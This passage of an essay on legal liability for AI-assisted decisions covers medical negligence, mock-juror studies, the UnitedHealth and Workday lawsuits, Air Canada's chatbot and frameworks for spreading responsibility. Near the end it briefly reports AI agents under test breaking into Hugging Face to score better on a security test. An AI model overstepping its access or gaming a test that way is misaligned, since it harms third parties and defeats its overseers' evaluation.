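Suing the developer is much harder. The patient would have to identify and prove a defect in the program, which could require expensive experts. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Lawton and colleagues say that software doesn't appear to count as a product under the Act unless it comes with hardware. Even when it does, the court considers whether the product was defective when the maker supplied it, so later updates don't count. The developer can also argue that nobody could have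 discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

The doctor can ask a court to make the developer contribute to the damages, but she would have to prove that the developer was liable to the patient, which raises the same difficulties. The developer's contract may also rule out such claims.

Patients can also sue a hospital for its own failings, such as poor training. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe a clinic where suing the clinic might be fairer than suing its doctors. The clinic buys a diagnostic tool that outperforms doctors in studies, has its doctors check the tool's output instead of fully assessing patients, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. Most of the doctors would probably approve whatever the tool suggests. Giorgetti and colleagues fear that they would become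 "liability sponges" for a workflow the clinic designed, much as Marta did for the city's quota.

The doctor is the easiest defendant for these reasons, but the patient still has to prove negligence. A doctor who reasonably relied on a good tool wasn't negligent and isn't liable. The patient may then get no compensation from anyone, which is closer to a responsibility gap than to a liability sink.

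### Who pays and who gets the blame

In England, patients normally bring claims about NHS hospital care against the trust, and a state indemnity scheme covers the damages. A similar scheme has covered general practitioners since 2019. An NHS doctor therefore rarely pays damages herself, and if the developer is not held liable, the public pays most of the cost.

American patients commonly sue doctors by name. Malpractice insurance usually pays, whether the doctor or her employer bought it, but a large award can exceed the policy's limit. Insurers must report payments they make on a doctor's behalf to a national database, which hospitals check before letting her practise there.

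A doctor who pays no damages can still suffer. Vicarious liability depends on the employee having been at fault, so a claim that the employer pays can still leave a finding of negligence against her. In the UK, the General Medical Council can investigate her fitness to practise no matter who paid. Lawton and colleagues also describe "second victims", clinicians who develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress after harming a patient. Many cope partly by learning from the mistake, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the AI made it.

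### How courts judge a doctor's decision

Doctors can be wrong without falling below the legal standard of care. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was badly hurt during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about those precautions. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In *Bolitho* (1997), the court added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so doctors can't defend an illogical practice just by showing that their colleagues share it.

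American courts traditionally judged doctors against customary practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) note in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that some courts now ask what a reasonable physician would do. Both approaches compare the doctor with other doctors, so a patient who shows only that a machine would have got the answer right has not yet shown negligence.

The learned-intermediary doctrine, which most American states accept, gives the makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices a further defence. A maker can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and chooses the treatment. If a developer told doctors that its stroke tool often misses small bleeds, it could argue that it had met this duty. An injured patient would then have a better chance of winning a case against a doctor who ignored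 the warning than against the developer.

The learned intermediary doctrine applies only to warnings. It doesn't protect a developer that gave an inadequate warning or designed its program badly. It also fits AI awkwardly because it depends on the doctor understanding the risk well enough to weigh it for her patient, which is hard when she can't tell why a program reached its conclusion.

### Following or rejecting the advice

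Samira, a radiologist, is reading the brain scan of a man whose left arm has suddenly gone weak. An AI tool has also analyzed the scan. A clot-dissolving drug may limit the damage if a clot is blocking an artery, but it could be catastrophic if he is bleeding into the brain.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Samira follows it | She causes no harm, so a claim is unlikely | Liability is plausible if a reasonable radiologist would have caught the mistake |
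| Samira rejects it | Liability is plausible if she had no good reason | She causes no harm, so a claim is unlikely |

Samira could be liable if the AI reports no bleeding, she agrees, and the drug injures the patient. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that relying on a tool is normally reasonable if a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS, has recommended it. The recommendation protects her less if she used the tool for something it wasn't designed for, if nobody had tested it on patients like this one, or if other evidence contradicted its conclusion. When a mistake could be fatal, Berz thinks an output with no discernible rationale may itself call for further tests.

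If the AI flags a bleed and Samira wrongly dismisses it, the patient's lawyer can point to a correct warning in the file. That alone doesn't make her negligent. She might have had a good reason, such as the bright spot looking like a calcium deposit seen on last year's scan. If she can't give any reason, her defence is much weaker.

Following an AI's false alarm can be legally safer for a clinician than dismissing a true one, even when the harm is equally serious. Suppose the AI flags a bleed that isn't there, Samira agrees, and the man goes without the drug and never recovers the use of his arm. To win a lawsuit, he would have to prove that the drug would probably have saved it, which may be very difficult.

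Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool calls it highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have unnecessary treatment. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify skipping the biopsy, and may be liable if the tool proves right.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

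Legal scholars once worried mainly about doctors who *followed* unusual advice from a machine. Tobia and colleagues tested this concern in a March 2020 experiment, analyzing responses from 1,356 American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

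Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Reasonableness, 2020 | Reasonableness, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Large | Large | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Standard | Large | 4.55 | 5.03 |
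| Large | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, participants rated either dose 1.22 points higher when the AI supported it, and rated the standard dose 0.68 points higher than the other. They gave the AI's support more weight than ordinary medical practice. They were also harder on doctors who rejected the AI's advice than on those who accepted it. Tobia and colleagues point out that the rejected advice was good and the accepted advice was bad.

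The order of the ratings was the same in 2023, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points. Some of the drop may come from small differences in how the researchers recruited people and worded the question. Even the lowest-rated decision in 2023 scored above the midpoint of the scale, although the patient had been harmed.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the American public, but they too rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable (5.31) than accepting it (6.03).

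Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a case closer to Samira's in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. The share was 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

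So the AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist much more than its agreement helped her. In the version where both had missed the bleed, telling people how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein believes many people assume AI is always right, and says they are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn it isn't.

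Error rates matter because a jury only hears about the flag that turned out to be right. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy women, in a population where 1 per cent have breast cancer. Among 1,000 women, the test flags 9 of the 10 who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who don't. If an AI tool performed like this, about ten out of eleven flags would be false alarms. A radiologist would still have to look into each one, but if she dismissed one that turned out to be right, jurors who didn't know these figures might think she had ignored a reliable warning.

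Bernstein's team then tested whether a change in routine would help, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read that an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when she had read it once on her own and again with the AI's result. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

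The patient in that story suffered the same brain damage either way, so the second reading helped the radiologist's defence but not the patient. It might help real patients, since people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's tend to rely on the AI less. But it takes time, and a hospital that bought the tool to get through more scans may not want to pay for that time.

The penalty for disagreeing with AI might shrink in court, where real jurors would hear opposing experts and deliberate. The extra blame for the human similarly shrank in the largest car-crash study. But doctors may change how they work before anyone finds out how courts will treat them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried that overriding the tool left them legally vulnerable. If that worry leads them to accept doubtful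 flags, more patients will have tests or treatment they don't need, and few of those patients will sue.

### What courts have decided

There is little case law on medical AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of these decisions were unrelated to medicine, and many concerned conventional programs, which courts didn't seem to distinguish from AI.

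*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) is the case closest to what Lawton and colleagues fear. A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". The physicians followed its output, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement gave physicians the final decision and partly because the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law.

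That is how a liability sink would work, but a court that lets a claim go to trial has not found the physicians negligent. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The physicians' mistake counted as evidence of bad design, which is how Lederer had wanted operators' mistakes to be treated in aviation. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital*, the claim was against a hospital that had allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope.

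Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle to hold developers liable unless they can identify a specific design defect, which is especially hard with AI. This supports half of the argument by Lawton and colleagues. But Mello and Guha also found that AI's opacity makes it harder to win against the doctor. A tool may work well for most patients and badly for a few, so it is difficult to prove that the doctor should have known its output was unreliable for a particular patient. Some patients may therefore recover nothing from the developer or the doctor.

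We can't tell from 51 assorted decisions how often clinicians bear the liability for a machine's mistake. Many malpractice claims settle without a judgment, and the rest can take years. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit involving ultrasound came more than ten years after it was introduced, the first involving CT scanning after eight years and the first involving MRI after four. The small number of AI cases in early 2024 is therefore weak evidence that clinicians are safe from liability. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still thought there were too few real negligence cases, and gave this as a reason to run experiments.

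Uncertainty about who is liable can also cause harm. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello worries that lawyers' strong warnings about AI could stop hospitals from using tools that would help patients.

### When must a doctor follow a better machine?

In 2019, Michael Froomkin and two co-authors predicted that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines that are demonstrably better at diagnosis. Berz disagrees, at least about English law. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and it may do worse than that doctor would for a patient from a group that was rare in its training data.

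On Berz's account, a doctor may use a tool if regulators have approved it, it suits the patient, and the patient has given informed consent. Otherwise, the doctor must not use it. If developers know that the tool is less accurate for people like the patient, for example, the doctor may have to say so to get informed consent.

The duty to use the tool arises only if a body such as NICE has also endorsed it and the clinician has enough information about its purpose, data and limits. Berz adds that she has a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if she can understand in clinical terms why the tool made it. Even then she can depart from it, but she has to explain why. The patient's refusal or evidence that his case was outside the tool's range would be a good reason, but a general unease about AI would not.

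This would move some of the burden from doctors to the institutions that assess the tools, because a doctor could defend herself by showing that she followed their guidance. The requirement for an explanation is more doubtful. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Berz replies that AI tools don't yet go through comparable testing. But if a tool had gone through such testing and saved lives, it isn't obvious why a doctor should be free to ignore it because its advice can't be explained. Giorgetti and colleagues add that explanations of opaque systems are only approximations and can mislead.

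Berz's advice on records is easier to accept. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*, an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. A hospital that doesn't keep its AI tool's outputs could face similar treatment. Records can also protect a doctor. If Samira writes "matches calcium deposit on last year's scan" when she dismisses a flag, she has evidence that she considered the warning.

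### Would it help if the tool gave no recommendation?

Lawton and colleagues would rather change what the tool tells the doctor. The diabetes program could predict the patient's blood sugar and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, rather than recommend insulin, and doctor and patient could decide together. In a more ambitious version, the AI would also talk to the patient directly. They admit the doctor might still be liable, but think she would accept liability more readily for a decision she understood and controlled.

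They also want the UK to reform product liability so that it covers software, as the EU was then proposing to do. They discuss Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham's suggestion that clinicians and developers pay into a shared insurance scheme for harm involving AI.

But information can be as awkward to disregard as a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues say that most radiology tools already work roughly as they propose, by highlighting areas and possible diagnoses and leaving the report to the radiologist. Bernstein's mock jurors judged a radiologist who used a similar tool. The AI had pointed to a bleed without telling her what to do about it, and the jurors still blamed her more for disagreeing with it.

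## How do organisations pass responsibility to reviewers, customers or the machine?

The developer of the heart-screening program in *Sampson* avoided an ordinary negligence claim partly because its licence agreement left the final decision to physicians. Other organisations have argued that their own staff made the decision, that a customer had agreed to check the output, or that the machine acted on its own. Judges have considered all these arguments, but the two largest cases are still at the stage where the court decides only which claims can go ahead.

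### UnitedHealth and the length of a nursing stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. After a patient leaves hospital, her plan may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. A program called nH Predict estimates how long she will need to stay by comparing her with similar past patients. In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's plans and the estates of some who had died sued the company and its subsidiary naviHealth, alleging that the companies used the program in place of doctors to cut off coverage.

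UnitedHealth replies that doctors make those decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve a longer stay, but only medical directors, who are licensed physicians, can deny one. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for the patient's discharge and to help choose when to review her case. A coordinator who can't tell whether the patient still qualifies refers the case to a medical director. UnitedHealth says the directors judge each case by Medicare's criteria without relying on the program. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

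The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024), by contrast, alleges that the companies set targets to keep stays within 1 per cent of the program's estimate and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from it. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. A coordinator who had to meet that target for every patient would have had practically no discretion, but if it applied to her average, she could have balanced a longer stay against a shorter one.

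Healthcare Finance News noted that the news site STAT had already reported such a target. According to Brown (2023) in the Wisconsin Law Journal, STAT had reviewed internal documents, and employees could lose their jobs for missing the target. The plaintiffs in *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* (2024) make the same allegation against another insurer, but they also cite STAT's investigation, so their lawsuit adds little independent support. No court has yet found that the target existed or that anyone lost a job over it.

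Both sides could be partly right. Suppose the program predicts a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip, and her coordinator schedules a review for day 17. The coordinator thinks the patient needs another week but knows that approving it would hurt her performance rating. She refers the case to a medical director, who denies further coverage. A doctor made the decision, as UnitedHealth says, but the program influenced when he was asked to make it, and her performance target discouraged the coordinator from approving the longer stay herself.

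### What the Minnesota court has decided so far

In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let part of the case against UnitedHealth go ahead but dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with it, survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth's defence is therefore that it did what it promised, and the court will have to decide whether that is true.

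At this stage Tunheim had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. They also say that very few patients appeal. Those who do may have the strongest cases, so even if the 90 per cent figure is correct, the share of all denials that were wrong could be lower.

Tunheim also noted that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict", citing a footnote in a 2024 brief. The company's 2026 brief describes in detail how coordinators use the program. The two briefs don't necessarily conflict, because UnitedHealth may have meant in the footnote only that the program didn't make coverage decisions, which is still its position.

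In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators since November 2017. The Minnesota court's *Order* (2026) rejected the company's argument that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny coverage. UnitedHealth must also produce documents about its internal AI review board and the savings it expected on this kind of care, but not the program's source code. The judge expressly left for later whether nH Predict decides coverage.

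The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth took over reviewing these cases when the program came into use, so we can't tell how much of the increase the program caused, because stricter doctors could have had the same effect.

The case is still some way from trial. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 1 September, allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

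### Workday says that employers decide

UnitedHealth places responsibility on doctors who work for it, while Workday places it on the employers who buy its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's tools to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that one company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

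Workday's position, as Montgomery (2026) summarises it in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, is that its software evaluates qualifications and the employer chooses. The company also argued that federal discrimination law didn't cover it because it was only a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin (2024) rejected that argument at the first stage of the case. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent. She wrote that employers can't avoid liability by handing their hiring to someone else. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose.

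In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she held that the applicants could use common evidence to show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. The ruling made Workday's argument about employers less useful for keeping the applicants' cases separate.

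A ruling of 22 June 2026 went further under California law. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent depended on whether its customers were liable. Lin disagreed and held that an agent answers directly for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood. She struck out one plaintiff's race claim and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that two weeks later she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a separate ruling on the age claims.

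Lin has rejected the idea that a vendor is exempt from discrimination law simply because somebody else makes the final choice. The EU Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about SCHUFA's credit scores. None of the Workday rulings establishes that the company's tools discriminate. Workday could still show that they don't, or that employers rejected the applicants for their own reasons.

In both American cases, the plaintiffs want money from the companies, UnitedHealth and Workday, not from the reviewers. The companies mention doctors and recruiters to explain who made the decisions. If that defence succeeds, the patient or applicant may recover nothing from the company, but a recruiter or coordinator won't necessarily have to pay instead. These cases are therefore better evidence that companies try to avoid liability than that individual employees become liability sponges.

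### When the customer has agreed to check

An AI provider can use its contract to assign responsibility to the customer before a failure occurs. OpenAI's terms for business customers make the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses the model's output and for checking that the output is accurate and suitable. Anthropic's commercial terms likewise leave the customer to evaluate outputs and decide when a human should review them.

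There is a good argument for such terms. The same model might write birthday messages for one customer and recommend stopping benefits for another, and the provider can't test it for every use. The customer knows what is at stake and can decide how much checking is worthwhile. The argument is weaker when the provider knows something the customer can't find out, for example that the model does badly with a certain kind of record.

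Providers do accept some risks. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have each promised to cover business customers' losses from certain copyright claims. A customer can't inspect everything a model learned from, so it makes sense for the provider to bear that risk. By the same reasoning, a provider should bear more of the risk of inaccurate output when the customer has no practical way to check it.

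These contracts also bind only the parties who sign them. If Marta's city accepts such terms, the provider can use them against the city, but Ines never agreed to them and can still try to sue the provider. Someone at the city has to do the checking the contract requires. A manager who signs the contract and then gives Marta 72 seconds a case has promised the provider checks that Marta can't do in that time.

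Courts have sometimes accepted that users should check a chatbot's output. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that the claim was false and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about such errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, in part because they had stood by the decisions after others questioned them.

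The lawyers deserved the blame by the tests that applied to Owen, who approved a recommendation without opening the file. They could have looked up the cases in a legal database, had a professional duty to do so, and had no quota of briefs to meet. Both rulings involved users who had another source and time to consult it, so they give much less support to a provider whose customer's reviewers lack both.

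### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a funeral after his grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to refund the difference because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

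In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He noted that the airline hadn't explained why it thought it wasn't liable. People often say, as Montgomery does, that Air Canada itself called the chatbot a separate entity, but in the decision this is Rivers's description of the airline's argument.

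Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada also argued that the chatbot had given Moffatt a link to a page with the correct policy, in effect saying that the customer must check. Rivers replied that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. Unlike a traveller, a business may have agreed by contract to review a model's output, and it can hire people to do so.

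The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But the airline's first argument would fail for a more general reason. No employee wrote the wrong sentence for Moffatt, but somebody could still have been at fault for not testing the chatbot, as the vendor could in Ines's case. Some legislatures have since barred companies from using a system's autonomy as a defence.

### Meta and its contractor

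Organisations can also pass responsibility to one another. Meta attributed an incident during AI testing in August 2026 to a misconfiguration by its contractor Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Even if Meta is right, its explanation leaves open who specified how the test should run, whether anyone at Meta checked the configuration, and whether Meta could have stopped the test.

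The French appeal court's reasoning about Flight 447 applies here too, because one party's mistake doesn't cancel another's failure to prevent it. Irregular is also much better placed than Marta to defend itself, because it is a company that can negotiate its contracts, keep its own records and dispute its client's account in public. Naming a contractor would be closer to making it a liability sponge if it had warned its client about the configuration and the client had told it to carry on.

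### Do firms choose whichever account suits them?

Montgomery argues that an institution will say either that the system acted alone or that a human decided, whichever helps it more. In this view, Elish's moral crumple zone, where a human takes the blame, and the autonomous machine become "two settings on one switch".

The examples don't quite show that firms switch between accounts of who is responsible. Air Canada blamed a chatbot and Workday pointed to employers, but they are different companies with different products. Showing a switch would require one firm to give conflicting accounts of the same kind of decision. Even conflicting arguments in a lawsuit would be weak evidence, since lawyers may argue in the alternative, for example that the client didn't do something and that it was lawful anyway.

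An organisation can also be telling the truth when it says that responsibility is divided. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of disaster research to argue that accidents usually have several causes in combination, and sometimes happen when every component works as intended. A vendor that says "we produce the score and the employer decides" may be describing its part accurately. But Kroll and colleagues complain that many approaches to AI safety end up passing responsibility to front-line developers or to the people who use the tools.

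| What investigators might find | Does it suggest deliberate deflection? |
|---|---|
| Different companies make opposite arguments | No, since each may be describing its own system |
| Reviewers agree with the system almost every time | Not by itself, since the system may usually be right |
| A contract requires the customer to check | Only if the provider knows that the customer can't |
| A firm tells buyers that its software decides and tells a court that people do | Yes, if both statements are about the same feature as customers normally use it |
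| Managers punish reviewers who disagree, and the firm presents those reviewers as independent | Yes |
| Internal messages show that the firm added a reviewer mainly for legal protection | Yes, and this would be the best evidence |

Workday's statements may conflict. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's website advertised that it could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "dispositioning" to mean recording the outcome of an application, which is often a rejection. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that employers make every choice, unless the employers set the rules that the software applies. In that case they did decide, but in advance and without looking at Mobley's application. The evidence will have to show who wrote the rules and whether any employer could tell what the software's scores were based on.

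Responsibility can also be misplaced unintentionally, as when a vendor and its customer each sincerely rely on the other to catch mistakes. A court that looked only for bad faith would miss such cases, so it also needs to ask what each party knew and could have done.

The records UnitedHealth has to produce could help decide its case. If coordinators lost bonuses or jobs for approving stays beyond the program's estimate, it would be misleading to say that clinicians were free to decide, even if a doctor signed every denial. If coordinators regularly approved longer stays and nothing happened to them, the company's account would be much more believable. Investigators could then compare, among equally ill patients, how often medical directors denied coverage on the date the program had predicted and how often they did so on other dates.

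## How could responsibility be spread over the life of a system?

The members suing UnitedHealth over denials needed a court order, years after those denials, to get records of how the company had evaluated and disciplined its coordinators. Some researchers and officials would rather define in advance each party's duties for the choices it makes, from setting a system's objective to retiring it.

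Suppose Marta's city has bought another program, a machine-learning model that predicts which claimants no longer qualify for benefits. A software company developed it, and a contractor, the integrator, connected it to the national wage register. One spring the register switches from sending weekly pay figures to monthly ones. It emails a notice to the integrator, whose staff do nothing, so the program goes on treating every figure as weekly. Tomasz earns €150 a week, or €650 a month. The program treats the €650 as weekly pay, far above the €300 limit, and recommends stopping his payments, which Marta approves.

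The same thing happens to other claimants with part-time jobs. The program normally recommends about 40 stops a day, but within a week it is recommending 130. The city's managers see the total on a dashboard and assume the program is catching more fraud.

### Drawing a map of the failure

Porter and colleagues offer a way to diagram who was responsible for what in such a case. The basic link in their diagrams reads "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and other links show one occurrence causing another. The actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution, and its responsibility can be causal, legal, moral or role-based.

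They distinguish seven types of occurrence. Decisions\*, actions\* and omissions\*, which are failures to produce anything, belong to the AI system. The star separates them from the next three types, which are the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions. The seventh type is a consequence, such as an injury or a lost payment. The star is useful because an investigator who finds a decision\* has to keep looking for the people behind it.

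An investigator could map Tomasz's case like this:

1. Choose the consequence to explain, which is the loss of his payments.
2. Work backwards through the causes. These include the program's recommendation (a decision\*), the integrator's failure to adapt the connection (an omission), Marta's approval (an action) and the managers' rule that an approval takes effect at once (a decision).
3. Add the tasks and duties that each actor had at each point.
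4. Mark who might be legally liable, by asking whether anyone breached a legal duty.
5. Ask whether each person or institution could practically have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result.

The city would probably learn most from adding the tasks and duties. Several managers could see that recommendations had jumped from 40 to 130, but nobody had the job of finding out why.

Porter and colleagues work through a fictional collision between a crewless cargo ship and a ship with a crew. A remote operator sees the danger, but loses her connection before she can change the cargo ship's course. The cargo ship switches to autonomous mode, but its software can't identify the other ship in time because the cameras are badly maintained and covered in salt. Several sailors die. The operator couldn't have steered the ship without a connection, so she isn't to blame for failing to do so.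 But if she could have warned the other crew and didn't, the investigators would add that omission to the map as a possible reason to blame her.

The example also suggests that the operator isn't always the easiest party to sue. Porter and colleagues expect that a lawyer might pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because dirty lenses are much easier to prove than a software fault.

Someone still has to judge whether each arrow belongs on the map and what each party could have foreseen. Porter and colleagues illustrate the method but don't test whether separate investigators would draw the same map.

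### Hilbert's five layers

A map like this works backwards from a harm. Martin Hilbert, who studies communication and computing at the University of California, Davis, starts instead with intentions. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), he divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers and asks what people intended at each.

| Layer | What people decide | Who decides, according to Hilbert | In Tomasz's case |
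|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | Investors and developers | To find claimants who no longer qualify |
| Training and alignment | Data, design and corrections | Developers | Which old cases the model learns from |
| Deployment | Setting, audience and safeguards | Providers and deployers | To connect the register and let approvals take effect at once |
| Use | Instructions and prompts | End users | To approve a recommendation |
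| Continuing care | How to respond to signs of failure | End users and operators | To look into the sudden rise, or not |

A choice at the top of the table can cause harm that nobody further down can easily correct. Hilbert cites a program that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers had it predict healthcare costs instead of health needs, and it favoured White patients over Black patients who were sicker. Even a nurse who checked each score carefully would have been checking a prediction of costs.

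At each layer, Hilbert asks whether we can attribute a choice to a particular party, whether that choice foreseeably caused the harm, and how large the party's share of responsibility is. To deal with unpredictable outputs, he compares an AI system to a die. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. Suppose rolling a particular number five times in a row, which happens about once in 7,800 attempts, would cause damage. The maker could foresee that and should warn people. Someone who read a clear warning and kept rolling could then be the one responsible. In this comparison, a language model is a die with an astronomical number of sides, and its makers can answer for the odds without having chosen the words it produces.

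He applies the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, to try to score better on a security test. Nobody had told them to break in, but people had given them the goal and switched off safety filters to measure what the model could do.

Hilbert concludes that, at least for current AI systems, an unbroken chain of human intention lies behind the output. That is plausible, but it shows only that someone's choice always contributed, not that anyone was at fault. Hilbert's own test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. If no careful person could have foreseen it, Matthias's responsibility gap would remain even though the chain was unbroken.

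His last layer could also make the wrong person responsible. His table lists end users, consumers and operators under continuing care, although elsewhere he wants every party to watch for failures after launch. If the city followed the table, Marta might have to answer for missing the change in the data, even though the notice about it had gone to the integrator and the total that tripled was on the managers' dashboard.

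Hilbert is more convincing when he argues that developers could often have chosen differently. He cites a child-safety benchmark that scores how well models avoid emotional grooming and manipulation. GPT-4o scored 8 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77 per cent. Test scores don't measure harm to real children, but differences this large are hard to explain by an unavoidable limit of the technology.

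His account of the law needs more caution. He writes that a court held a company liable in *Mobley v. Workday*, but the judge has only allowed claims to go ahead. He also discloses that he has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

### Nobody sees the whole chain

Many systems lack the tidy order of Hilbert's layers, which resemble stages on a production line. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) explain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that organisations increasingly build software out of services that other companies continue to run and change, and that typically no one controls the whole chain. Data moves between these companies each time someone uses the product, and its route may vary from one use to the next.

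An organisation can usually identify the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which it can't see. The developer of the city's program knows the integrator but may not know where the wage figures come from. The city knows about the register but doesn't receive its notices. Companies that build on language models have a similar problem with system prompts, the standing instructions they add to a model. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only the prompts it added, even though all the prompts together shape the model's answer.

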